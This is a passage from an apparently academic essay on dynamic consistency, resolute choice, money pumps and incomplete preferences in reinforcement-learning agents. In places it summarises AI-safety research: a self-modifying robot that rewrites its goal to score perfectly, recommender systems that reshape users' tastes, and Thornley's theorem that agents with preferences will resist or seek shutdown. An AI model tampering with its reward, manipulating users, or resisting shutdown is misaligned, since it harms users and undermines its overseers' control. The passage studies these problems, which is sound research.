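Otherwise the combined reward has to depend on history. Pitis proposes enlarging the state, which adds one parameter per objective. In the example, the agent can keep track of how much each objective has been discounted since the start. On the second day, working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent works. Like the agents with fixed weights for dates, it keeps to its plan because its preferences between the remaining plans have not changed.

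This remedy increasingly favours the patient objective over time. The weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every day, so after ten days it is about 357 times its initial value. If a household robot combined the wishes of a patient and an impatient person in this way, it would soon act almost entirely for the patient one. Pitis also discusses a method that gives up some consistency for fairness between generations. The axioms alone do not determine how much consistency to give up.

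### Whether the fifth axiom is a requirement of rationality

The Markov Reward Theorem describes the preferences that a Markov reward can represent. The theorem would hold even if those preferences were foolish, so it gives an agent no reason to have them. Bowling and colleagues present the axioms as the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis outright. Pitis (2019) makes the stronger claim that "we should demand" dynamic consistency of a rational agent, and this claim needs a separate argument.

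Reasonable preferences can easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose someone eats pasta or rice every evening and values variety, so that a meal is worth 1 if it differs from the last one and 0 if it repeats it. On the first evening she is indifferent between the two, but after pasta she prefers rice. No value of γ fits, because multiplying a value difference of zero by any number can't produce a preference. Yet she can plan a month of dinners and never want to change the plan, as long as she remembers what she ate the evening before. If the state includes the previous meal, a Markov reward can represent her preferences.

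Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it is reasonable for it to contain everything needed to compare futures. The dinner example shows that a state can be sufficient for prediction but not for comparison. The diner can predict how today's pasta will taste without knowing about yesterday's, but she needs to know about yesterday's to decide what she wants.

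We can always satisfy the fifth axiom by putting enough of the past into the state. In the extreme case the state is the whole history, and the axiom rules nothing out. In his 2019 paper, Pitis builds a smaller state by grouping histories that end in the same place and leave the agent with the same ranking of policies. Even an environment with only a few states may have uncountably many of these groups. The axiom is therefore mostly a convenience. It limits what the agent has to remember, and standard learning algorithms depend on that limit.

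An agent that violates the axiom becomes dynamically inconsistent if it ignores the part of the past that its preferences depend on. The gym agent does this when it restarts its discounting at the door instead of including the time elapsed since the start in its state.

The theorem also helps distinguish two parts of separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Independence concerns branches that did not happen, and the fifth axiom concerns events that did. Someone could reasonably accept one part and reject the other. The diner cares about what she ate yesterday but not about what she might have eaten, so she violates only the fifth axiom. The cautious agent in the Allais tree cares about a prize it might have received, so it violates independence. Hammond's argument from decision trees supports independence but not the fifth axiom, because the final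 consequences in his trees can include the whole history.

### Objections to the other axioms

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept the theorem and treat it as a warning to designers that a Markov reward commits the agent to all five axioms, whether or not the goal fits them. They question completeness, asking how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. They also point out that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. They ask researchers to learn what rewards exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon rewards. Whether rational agents need complete preferences is a separate debate that centers on money-pump arguments.

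Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate both axioms. They say completeness fails because evolution fills many niches with organisms that no single scale can rank. For example, grass is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. They add that evolution only requires organisms to be good enough to survive and reproduce, which they think gives no complete ranking.

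This argument is weak as an objection to the reward hypothesis. We can't rank grass against grasshoppers, but it doesn't follow that a grasshopper, or any other agent, has incomplete preferences between outcomes for itself. And a pass-or-fail standard does give a complete ranking, in which all outcomes that pass are equally good and better than all that fail. A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing represents this ranking.

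Their case against independence is stronger. They accept that an animal might combine several needs into one number, so having several needs does not refute the hypothesis. But they argue that bodily needs work like limits. An animal must keep its temperature and acidity within a survivable range, and it gains little by improving them further. If it gathers food subject to a limit on expected risk, its preferences can violate independence, as the example of the two patches showed. This conclusion depends on the limit applying to expected risk. An animal that instead maximises expected utility, with a very low utility for death, satisfies independence and can still be very careful.

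### Fixed discounting and delayed harm

Even a designer who accepts all five axioms has to choose the discount factors. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed factor is not a neutral choice for an agent that learns throughout a single, uninterrupted lifetime. In their example, a harmful plan brings an immediate benefit B but makes a penalty C unavoidable d steps later. An agent with discount factor γ chooses this plan over a safe plan worth 0 whenever B is greater than γᵈ·C.

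With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10,000 that arrives after 1,000 steps is discounted to about 0.43, so an immediate benefit of 1 outweighs it. When the penalty is 100 steps away, it is discounted to only about 3,660, but by then the agent can no longer avoid it. The agent is dynamically consistent throughout. It never abandons an earlier preference for avoiding the penalty, so a test for consistency would not detect the problem.

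Meinert and colleagues argue that the risk of an early end justifies discounting for an agent meant to continue indefinitely only if that risk is real. Of the alternatives they consider, a fixed horizon ignores everything beyond the cutoff. Average reward gives all steps equal weight, but the effect of any single finite harm on the average shrinks towards zero over time. Setting γ very close to 1 can help in some environments, but how close it needs to be depends on the delays in that environment, and such a high γ can make learning harder.

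When a harm should be avoided regardless of its timing, Meinert and colleagues recommend an explicit constraint instead of an arbitrary large penalty. If the constraint limits an expected total, like the animal's limit on danger, it can violate independence and continuity, in which case no Markov reward can represent the goal. An agent that recalculates such a limit at every step may also abandon its plans as chance events resolve. To prevent that, the designer has to specify how much of the original limit remains after each event.

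## Philosophical arguments on keeping to a plan

The resolute chooser exercises when it reaches the gym door, even though at that moment it values exercising at −1 and going home at 0. The definition of a resolute policy describes this behavior but doesn't include a reason for the agent to follow it. Several philosophers have tried to supply one that appeals only to the agent's own ends.

### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

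McClennen sees resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's selves at different times. He recommends keeping to a plan when, by each self's own preferences, doing so leaves every self at least as well off as sophisticated choice would and at least one self better off.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, tests this argument on someone who streams television during a coffee break. Her ranking of the outcomes changes after the first episode and later changes back:

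| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After one episode | Two | One | None |
| Afterwards | One | None | Two |

If she is sophisticated, she foresees that one episode would lead to two, so she watches none. If she resolves to watch one and keeps to it, she gets an outcome that, at all three times, she prefers to watching none. Watching none protects her from the temptation to watch a second episode, but she misses a first episode that she could have watched without giving in.

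The same argument does not support exercising in the gym example. The sophisticated agent never buys a membership, so at the later time it is at home with a value of 0. Exercising is worth −1 to the self at the door, so resolute choice makes that self worse off. But suppose that members get a free coffee worth 1.5 when they arrive. Buying and exercising is then worth 1.75 at the start and 0.5 at the door, while never buying is worth 0 at both times. Both selves now do better if the agent is resolute, even though at the door it would still rather drink the coffee and leave.

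It seems odd that the agent's reason to exercise should depend on a free coffee. Thoma makes a similar complaint about someone who would now prefer to skip a pastry but knows she will want it at four o'clock. If she has no way to bind herself that requires a sacrifice, resolve can't spare her that sacrifice. Her present and later selves disagree, and McClennen's argument gives her no reason to resist the pastry.

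Thoma's main objection concerns the comparison with cooperation between people. The usual model is David Hume's story of two farmers whose fields ripen at different times. Each prefers helping each other to working alone, but would most like to receive help without returning it. The farmer whose field ripens first will have no reason to help once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both work alone. They would do better if the first farmer could promise to return the help and keep his promise.

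If a person's selves are like separate farmers, the later self never promised anything, because it did not exist when the earlier self made the plan. Thoma compares this later self to a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without asking. Returning the favour might be kind, but his own ends don't require it. If the selves are one agent who changes her mind, her new preferences replace the old ones. She then has no more reason to keep to the plan than a farmer has to impose promised help on a neighbour who no longer wants it. The comparison with farmers works only if the earlier preferences still count after the agent has dropped them and the later self regards the earlier promise as its own. Thoma doubts that both conditions can hold.

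A defender could reply that people often feel bound by their past resolutions. But if a resolution binds them only because they made it, the argument no longer depends on what each self gains.

Selves that want the same thing may also fail to cooperate. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an online essay, describes a man who stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he were rested. The essay models the selves of such an agent as players in a game who share one reward function. For example, suppose an agent with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 picks a reward of 0, 1 or 2 every day. It will pick 1 as long as it has always picked 1, and 0 forever after any departure. Continuing with 1 is worth 10, while switching to 2 is worth only 2, so every self picks 1 even though always picking 2 would be worth 20. Each self's beliefs about the others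 are correct. A sophisticated policy avoids this outcome because it must be best after every history, including those with a departure, where picking 0 is a mistake.

### Judging ways of deliberating

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that we should judge an agent's way of deliberating, rather than its individual acts, by how well it serves the agent's ends. On this view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. He proposed that someone who has made a resolution should carry it out unless doing so is worse than never having made it.

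The television viewer passes this test because without a resolution she would have watched nothing, and even after the first episode she prefers one episode to none. The original gym agent fails it because at the door it would rather never have bought the membership, but it passes when there is free coffee.

Gauthier's reasoning works best for Hume's farmers, whose preferences stay the same and so provide a fixed standard for judging ways of deliberating. Thoma points out that the viewer's standard changes along with her preferences. After one episode, she would most prefer a way of deliberating that lets her watch two.

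Gauthier later replied that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in future. The viewer, for instance, may want to watch a second episode today but only one tomorrow. She therefore has reason to want a general habit of resisting. Thoma answers that the viewer would prefer a habit with an exception for today. Gauthier's argument needs the further premise that she must treat similar cases alike, which does not follow from a concern with serving her present ends.

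### Whether resolve is possible

Even if an agent would benefit from being resolute, it may be unable to act against its present preference. Jaffray replies that the selves of one person share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other, so cooperation should be easier for them than for strangers. His attempt to make resolute choice computable, first published in 1998, includes a version that limits this cooperation. Each self accepts a plan only if, by its own standard, the plan is at most a fixed amount worse than the best it could secure.

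In the earlier urn example, the best plan was to wait for the coin toss and bet on the assigned colour, but after the toss the agent values a bet on red about 11.3 more than the assigned bet. It will carry out the best plan only if it tolerates a loss of that size. If it tolerates less, the remaining undominated plan is to wait and bet on red, which the first self values at 1 less than committing to the combined bet before the toss. If the tolerance is below 1, the first self rejects this plan too and cooperation fails.

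A program can still find the undominated plans by backward reasoning, as described earlier, and then remove those that some self would reject. The procedure takes the agent's tolerance as given and does not explain why a self would accept any loss.

Another objection is that resolve is really a change of preference. If the viewer turns the television off after one episode, perhaps she preferred to stop. This is true by definition if a preference is whatever disposes an agent to choose. Under that definition, the resolute chooser never acts against its preference, because its preference has not reversed.

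If a preference is instead a judgement about which option is better, it can differ from what the agent does. In the earlier example of an agent that cares about its worst outcomes, a program can act on a stored target of 10 even while it calculates, by reapplying its objective, that the sure option is better. The program runs the same way whether we call the stored target a plan or a preference. The substantive question is why the agent should keep the target instead of recalculating it.

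### The toxin puzzle

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day and bring no benefit, because you keep the money whether or not you drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

| Intend at midnight | Drink in the afternoon | Result |
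|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A million dollars |
| Yes | Yes | A million dollars and a day of illness |
| No | No | Nothing |
| No | Yes | A day of illness |

You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. The best result is to form the intention and not carry it out. But you can't intend to drink while you are confident that you won't, and you will be confident of that if you think clearly about tomorrow afternoon. You may therefore be unable to earn the money, even though you would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars.

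Unlike you, the television viewer benefits from carrying out her intention, because she gets her work done by stopping after one episode. Her preferences also reverse, whereas you never want to be ill for nothing. The toxin puzzle thus separates the question of whether it is good to have an intention from the question of whether it is good to act on it, which are easily confused in cases of temptation.

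Gauthier and McClennen accept that a rational agent would drink the toxin if adopting the plan was a good choice. Such an agent gets the money and is briefly ill, while one that always chooses the best available act gets nothing. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, takes a similar view, which he calls inceptive maximisation. On this view, an agent should follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. Greene argues that we should judge principles of choice by how reliably they produce what agents value, and he applies this standard to cases where others can reliably predict what the agent will do.

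A critic can accept that people who drink the toxin do better and still deny that drinking it is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Derek Parfit's case of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that his actions under its influence are rational. Likewise, a good reason to become someone who drinks the toxin may not be a reason to drink it.

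### Plans, resolutions and regret

Michael Bratman gives a different reason for keeping to plans. People have limited time and attention, so they settle some questions in advance and let those decisions guide later ones. Someone who has decided to cook pasta on Saturday can think about where to buy the ingredients without asking again what to cook. On Bratman's view, agents are under rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. This pressure helps when an agent's preferences are incomplete, as in the earlier example of Abraham, whose preferences allow him to turn back at the foot of the mountain even though that is worse than staying at home.

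For cases of temptation, Bratman adds a no-regret condition: other things being equal, an agent should not change a plan if it will later regret the change. The viewer will regret watching a second episode, so she should stop after the first. Someone who has earned the million dollars will not regret not drinking the toxin, so the condition gives her no reason to drink it. The condition also supports exercising in the original gym example, where McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments fail. If the agent doesn't exercise, it will wish that it had one step later, when the benefit of 30 would have arrived.

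However, an agent may not care about its future attitudes. Thoma imagines someone who expects that if she has a child, she will see less of her friends and mind this less. If she values her friends now, the prospect of caring less about them may give her a further reason not to have a child. She can take account of her future attitudes without adopting them, so a principle that requires her to defer to them goes beyond serving her present ends. According to the encyclopedia, Bratman has since changed his position and now suggests that an agent may be under rational pressure to change its current preferences to fit the plan. This would remove the conflict instead of requiring the agent to act against its preferences.

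Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention to resist an expected temptation, and argues that a habit of not reconsidering such intentions can be rational. At the gym door, an agent with this habit would go in without comparing exercise with going home. This partly answers the worry that resolve is impossible, because an agent that never makes the new comparison has no result to overrule. But the habit still needs a justification, and Thoma objects that Holton largely takes its advantages for granted. If the agent judges habits by its present preferences, then when tempted it will again favour a habit with an exception for today.

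Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires a prior plan. Suppose someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the internet. She must stop in time to finish, but no particular second is the right one to stop, because one more second of browsing never makes the difference. They argue that her goal of finishing permits her to stop at many points, even when one more second of browsing, considered alone, would be better, and that she is rational if she uses enough of these permissions. A prior plan to stop at three o'clock is not crucial.

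### Whether consistency binds everyone

Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, the view that every requirement of rationality concerns an agent's attitudes and choices at a single time, so no requirement connects choices at different times. If two people each act rationally and both end up worse off, as Hume's farmers do, we don't conclude that one of them was irrational. Hedden argues that a person whose choices at different times combine to produce a bad result need not be irrational either.

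This view still allows some criticism of a naive chooser. Someone who buys a gym membership every January, expects to go each time, and never goes is at fault when she buys, because her expectation conflicts with her evidence. But Hedden finds no fault with an agent that predicts its behaviour correctly and chooses what it prefers at the time, even if it ends up with nothing.

Thoma takes a position between Hedden's and the defences of resolute choice. Most decision theorists judge an agent's acts by its preferences between complete outcomes, but Thoma would judge them by more basic desires, such as the viewer's desires to be entertained and to finish her work. If those desires change after the first episode, the objections to McClennen and Gauthier still apply. If they support watching only one episode throughout, the viewer's preference for a second misrepresents what she wants, and she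 should stop simply because stopping serves her desires best.

Her desires might also be compatible with ranking either one episode or two episodes higher. If she switched between these rankings, her choices together could serve her desires badly. She could prevent this by keeping her preferences permanently stable, but also by acting against a preference at a crucial moment or changing it temporarily. Thoma concludes that the standard consistency requirements apply only to agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. Instrumental rationality is more permissive for other agents.

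An artificial agent may have no such desire. Its designer may want it to behave predictably, and so have a reason to build a consistent agent, but on Thoma's view the designer's wish doesn't give the agent itself a reason to be consistent.

### When an artificial agent should reconsider

Philosophers can show by argument, without experiments, that certain claims conflict. If an agent's present preferences are the only standard for its acts, and temptation really changes those preferences, then they can't give it a reason to resist. Philosophers can't establish by argument alone whether temptation changes people's basic desires or only their momentary preferences, or how often a habit of keeping plans benefits an agent, which depends on the agent's surroundings. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024) discusses simulations by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that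 never reconsidered a plan did best in a slowly changing world, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best in a very fast-changing one.

Cariani looks for a rule between these extremes. He starts from a design for planning programs that Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack based on Bratman's theory. Once such a program has adopted a plan, it ignores options that are incompatible with the plan unless a separate check lets one through. An option that passes the check makes the program deliberate again but does not by itself change the plan. The check has to take much less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the program might as well deliberate all the time.

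This rules out comparing the overall desirability of the new option and the current plan, because that is most of what deliberation does. Cariani's rule instead uses *known determinants* of desirability, the separate features that make options attractive and that the program can know at little or no cost. The program reconsiders if, for at least one such feature i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ,

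where dᵢ scores options on the feature and τᵢ is the threshold for it.

He illustrates the rule with Tileworld, a test environment in which an agent pushes tiles into holes on a grid to earn points while new holes keep appearing. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 4 points when one worth 7 appears. If the threshold for points is 2, the difference of 3 makes the agent reconsider.

A Tileworld agent may keep its plan even when a hole worth more points appears. One method of deliberation scores each hole by dividing its points by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed. Suppose each hole needs one tile. If the first hole is worth 4 points, is 6 steps from the agent and has a tile 1 step away, its score is 4/(6 + 2) = 0.5. If the new hole is worth 7 points, is 14 steps from the agent and has a tile 3 steps away, its score is 7/(14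 + 6) = 0.35.

The rule can also miss good options. Suppose the threshold for distance is 3 steps and a hole worth 6 points appears 3 steps away, with a tile 1 step from it. Its score is 6/(3 + 2) = 1.2, more than twice that of the current plan. But the agent ignores it because it is better by exactly 2 points and 3 steps, and neither difference exceeds its threshold. A designer can lower the thresholds or add features, such as progress towards a target score, but the agent then reconsiders more often or has to do more work in each check. Cariani leaves a comparison with other rules to future simulations.

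His rule reduces deliberation but doesn't by itself protect plans from temptation. At the gym door, going home scores 16 higher than exercising on immediate effort. If the threshold for effort is below 16, the agent reconsiders, and if it then deliberates with hyperbolic weights, it goes home.

### Whether an extended plan is more than a series of choices

In Bratman's theory, intentions have their own role in controlling action. Chandra Sripada's *valuationism* (2025) holds instead that people act on the values they consult at each decision, and that intentions explain little of their behavior. Many reinforcement learning models in neuroscience are built on the same view.

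*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that such models can't explain how people resist temptation. It considers someone who must do a burdensome task before Friday but can put it off each day, with a growing risk that something will prevent them from doing it. Psychological studies suggest that people can plan to do such tasks early in the week and then do them.

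For example, suppose the task costs 10, missing the deadline costs 100, and waiting from Monday to Tuesday adds a 5% risk of missing it. Waiting until Tuesday then has an expected cost of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, so an agent that minimises expected cost does the task on Monday and needs no lasting intention. If the agent instead doubles any immediate cost, doing the task on Monday counts as 20, which is more than 14.5, so it waits unless something else leads it to act early.

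The conference paper considers three explanations from reinforcement learning. Acting early might show that the task was not really burdensome. The agent might account for the rising risk and adopt a higher-level rule to control its choices. Or it might rehearse the task in advance and link the steps into a single sequence. The paper rejects all three because these models use memory only to supply information about the world and the available rewards, whereas a tempted agent has to remember its commitment and keep to it.

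This may be a fair criticism of current models, but it does not show a limit of reinforcement learning in general. A designer can include the commitment in the agent's state, as the earlier examples did with a clock or a running total. Each action is then a single choice based on value, and the agent still carries out its original plan. Evidence about what people store in memory and how it affects their choices would show whether people work this way.

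*Beyond Deliberation*, another 2026 conference paper, combines the two theories. It describes a person who chooses a career and months later finds that the plan no longer motivates her, although she has neither reconsidered it nor learned anything decisive. The paper suggests that memory processes gradually change the value and content of an intention while she is not deliberating. She starts to deliberate again only when signals of this change cross a threshold. Until then, the intention removes conflicting options before she evaluates them, including some she would value highly. If she could foresee that her plan would fade, she would have a form of dynamic inconsistency that comes from neither discounting nor attitudes to risk.

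### Agents whose goals change

Some changes of preference come from learning. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes these from fundamental changes, in which a person's wants change without new information about how to satisfy them. One example is a person who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. If such a change is foreseeable, the agent has to decide whether its current or future goals should guide its plans.

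An agent that can rewrite its own program faces this problem directly. In a 2016 paper on self-modification, Tom Everitt and colleagues compared three ways such an agent might value its future. Suppose a robot scores each step between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 by collecting cans. It could rewrite its goal so that every step scores 1 whatever happens, and it would then sit still instead of collecting cans.

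| Value function | Which goal scores the future | Expected later behaviour | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will then have | Follows the new goal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Stays as it is now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Follows the new goal | 0.5 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal because it will then get perfect scores. The ignorant robot does not foresee that the change would alter its behaviour, so it is indifferent and may rewrite its goal by accident or for a trivial benefit. The realistic robot refuses because it foresees that it would stop collecting cans. Everitt and colleagues proved that, if changes to an agent's program matter only through its later actions, an agent that starts with an optimal policy for the realistic value function never makes a change that lowers its expected value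 as measured by its original goal.

The ignorant agent makes the naive chooser's mistake, while the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated chooser. But the theorem assumes exponential discounting, and a realistic agent with hyperbolic discounting would have a reason to rewrite itself. At the start of the gym example, it could raise its return from 0 to 1 by fixing its present weights to dates, as described earlier, so it would give up any amount of return below 1 to make the change.

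The theorem shows what each kind of agent does, but not which standard an agent should use. Choosing a standard is especially hard when one agent acts for another whose goals it can influence. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced *dynamic reward* Markov decision processes to study this problem. In these models, a person's reward function may change over time, and an AI system's actions can affect how it changes.

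Suppose someone values a week of novels at 3 and a week of short videos at 1. A week of videos would change her tastes, so that she valued a further week of videos at 6 and novels at 0. A system chooses what to recommend for two weeks:

| Standard | Novels both weeks | Videos both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 6 | 2 |
| Her tastes in each week | 6 | 7 |
| Her tastes at the end | 6 | 12 |

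A system that adds up a user's satisfaction as it occurs recommends videos that change her tastes, although she would have rejected this change at the start. Judging the recommendations by her initial tastes avoids the problem in this case, but it could also prevent changes she would welcome, such as learning to enjoy difficult music.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of them, roughly, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might have. This resembles McClennen's requirement that no self lose by cooperating, and it has a similar drawback, since it rejects a policy that is much better than inaction according to most of those reward functions but slightly worse according to one.

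## Money-pump arguments and agents with incomplete preferences

Most agents in the earlier sections could rank all their options from best to worst at any moment. An agent whose preferences don't form a ranking can also choose badly over time, even if those preferences never change. The usual argument for this uses a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with.

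### Cyclic preferences

Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed the money-pump argument in 1955. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and he would pay a dollar to trade any computer for one he prefers. He starts with computer C and 100 dollars. He pays a dollar to trade C for B, another to trade B for A, and a third to trade A for C. He now has the computer he started with and 97 dollars.

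Cycles like this can come from comparisons that look sensible. Someone might take the more interesting of two jobs when their pay is close and the better-paid one when the gap is wide. If job A is fascinating and badly paid, job C is dull and very well paid, and job B is in between in both respects, this person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Foresight does not always protect Alex. Suppose he knows that a dealer will visit three times, each time offering to swap his current computer for the one he likes better, for a dollar. On the third visit, he will trade whatever he owns. On the second visit, he will also trade, because he always prefers to finish one step further round the cycle for one more dollar. On the first visit, he foresees both of these trades. If he refuses now, he will finish with A and 98 dollars, and if he accepts, he will finish with C and 97 dollars. He prefers the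 second outcome, so he accepts, even though he knows that he could keep C and all his money if he could rely on himself to refuse every offer.

An agent that ranks histories by a single scalar return can't have cyclic preferences, because if A has a higher return than B and B has a higher return than C, then A has a higher return than C. But this protects the agent only while its ranking stays the same. The naive gym agent ranks its options by return at every step and still wastes its membership fee, because its ranking changes.

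### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which nobody sets out to exploit the agent. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers to move up. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would rather be at 0 without the money.

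A scalar return would make the self-torturer stop at some setting. Suppose setting s is worth s − s²/800, where the first term represents the money and the second the pain. Setting 1,000 is then worth −250, which is less than setting 0 is worth. The value rises up to setting 400 and falls after that, so an agent maximizing it stops at 400. The agent avoids the loss because it counts increases in pain that are too small to feel. The self-torturer's preferences between adjacent settings ignore these increases, even though they add up to agony.

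He may be able to stop without changing those preferences. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that people can judge some outcomes in a preference loop acceptable and others unacceptable, and that these judgements go beyond their preferences between pairs of outcomes. The man could then have a reason to stop while his situation is still acceptable, even though he prefers the next setting. His case resembles the earlier one of the memo writer, who has to stop browsing in time.

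### Abraham's choice

An agent with incomplete preferences has no cycle, but it leaves some pairs of options neither ranked nor equally good. In John Broome's story, which the first section mentioned briefly, God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Abraham has three possible plans:

- *Stay:* refuse to set out, which saves Isaac.
- *Turn back:* set out, then save Isaac at the foot of the mountain.
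- *Sacrifice:* set out and obey.

Abraham can save Isaac by staying home or by setting out and then turning back. Staying home is better, because setting out damages the trust between father and son. Abraham can't rank either option against obeying God.

This differs from indifference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the standard test, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether a preference appears. If Abraham were indifferent between turning back and sacrificing, he would prefer staying to sacrificing, because he prefers staying to turning back. He has no such preference, so he is not indifferent.

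Suppose Abraham may choose any option unless a better one is still available. At home, he may set out, because doing so can lead to the sacrifice, which is not worse than staying. At the foot of the mountain, he may turn back, because that is not worse than the sacrifice. Both choices are permissible, but together they save Isaac in a worse way than staying home would have. Foresight doesn't rule this out, because at home he can't deduce which of the two permissible actions he will take at the mountain.

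Complete preferences would have prevented the loss. If Abraham preferred the sacrifice to turning back, he would go through with it after leaving home. If he ranked it equal to or below turning back, he would prefer staying home to both, so he would never leave.

### Gustafsson's argument and Petersen's reply

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses cases with this structure to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. The argument relies on separability. If only what can still happen matters, turning back at the foot of the mountain is permissible whatever Abraham gave up earlier. A rational agent's preferences should not permit a series of choices that leads to a foreseeable and certain loss. Abraham's do, so on this argument they are irrational.

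But Abraham's preferences don't force him to take the loss, since they let him either stay at home or go through with the sacrifice. Alex's preferences, by contrast, require every trade he makes. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) builds a formal reply on this distinction. An agent is *unexploitable* if no money pump can force it to take a loss, and *opportunistic* if its choice rule does not permit it to take one. An agent with both properties is *invulnerable*. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable if they follow a suitable rule for choosing over time.

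The rule takes account of options the agent has passed up. In Abraham's case, it excludes setting out and then turning back, because staying was available and better. He may stay, or he may set out and sacrifice Isaac, but once he has set out, he may not turn back.

A rule of this kind violates separability. Suppose that Abraham and Isaac had already been camping at the foot of the mountain when God gave the command. Abraham would never have passed up a better way to save Isaac, so the rule would let him either go home or obey. The actions still open to him could have the same consequences in both stories, including the same damage to trust, yet the rule permits going home only in the second.

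The rule doesn't require Abraham to act against a present preference, because he has none between turning back and the sacrifice. It therefore avoids the main objection to the resolute gym agent, who exercises while preferring to go home. Abraham only has to remember what he gave up, as the agents in earlier sections remembered the date or a running total.

In this story, however, the rule has the disturbing result that Abraham must now kill his son because he missed a better chance to save him. He could object that the damage to trust is done either way and has no bearing on whether Isaac should live. A defender of the rule can reply that he should have considered this before setting out. That would have been good advice before he left home, but it gives him no new reason to prefer the sacrifice once he is at the foot of the mountain. Someone who accepts separability will conclude that turning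 back is permissible and that the loss results from having conflicting values.

### From a possible loss to a conclusion about rationality

A money pump shows that a certain combination of preferences, choice rule and opportunities leads to a loss, but not that the agent will meet those opportunities. Alex loses money only if someone offers him the right trades in the right order, and he may stop trading when he notices that they lead to a loss. If the chance of meeting someone who offers those trades is one in a million, his expected loss from a three-dollar pump is far below a cent.

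We also can't tell from the loss whether the fault lies in Abraham's incomplete preferences or in his choice rule, because he could avoid the loss by completing his preferences or by changing the rule. An argument that he should complete his preferences therefore needs a separate reason to keep the rule fixed. Gustafsson's reason is separability. If the conflict between Abraham's values is real, inventing a ranking to avoid a loss would misrepresent what he cares about.

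These gaps matter for predictions about artificial agents. A common argument is that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, because they will avoid exploitation and only agents that act this way can avoid it. The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that this argument fails. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Bales and Petersen to support the broader claim that expected utility maximisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They suggest that designers could build tools whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but don't fit any overall utility function.

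Designing an agent with incomplete preferences takes more than leaving the weights on its objectives unspecified. A single scalar reward assumes that preferences are complete. Some programs instead keep several scores and list every option that no other option beats on all of them. Wang points out that this does not identify incomplete preferences either, because the list can include pairs that a person would rank immediately, such as preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake. It can also include pairs that a person considers equally good.

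### Preferences about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off. His motivation is a theorem he published in 2024 about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what would happen then.

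An agent with complete preferences avoids this result only when the two prospects are exactly equal in value. Any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie, so an agent that distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones will usually have a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference across a wide range of prospects, just as Abraham still has none after one way of saving Isaac improves.

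Thornley called the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal in *The Shutdown Problem*. A later version requires *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is a history that ends in shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories that end at the same time but none between trajectories that end at different times. For example, it prefers shutting down at noon with a score of 5 to shutting down at noon with a score of 4, but has no preference between either of these and shutting down in the evening with a score of 9.

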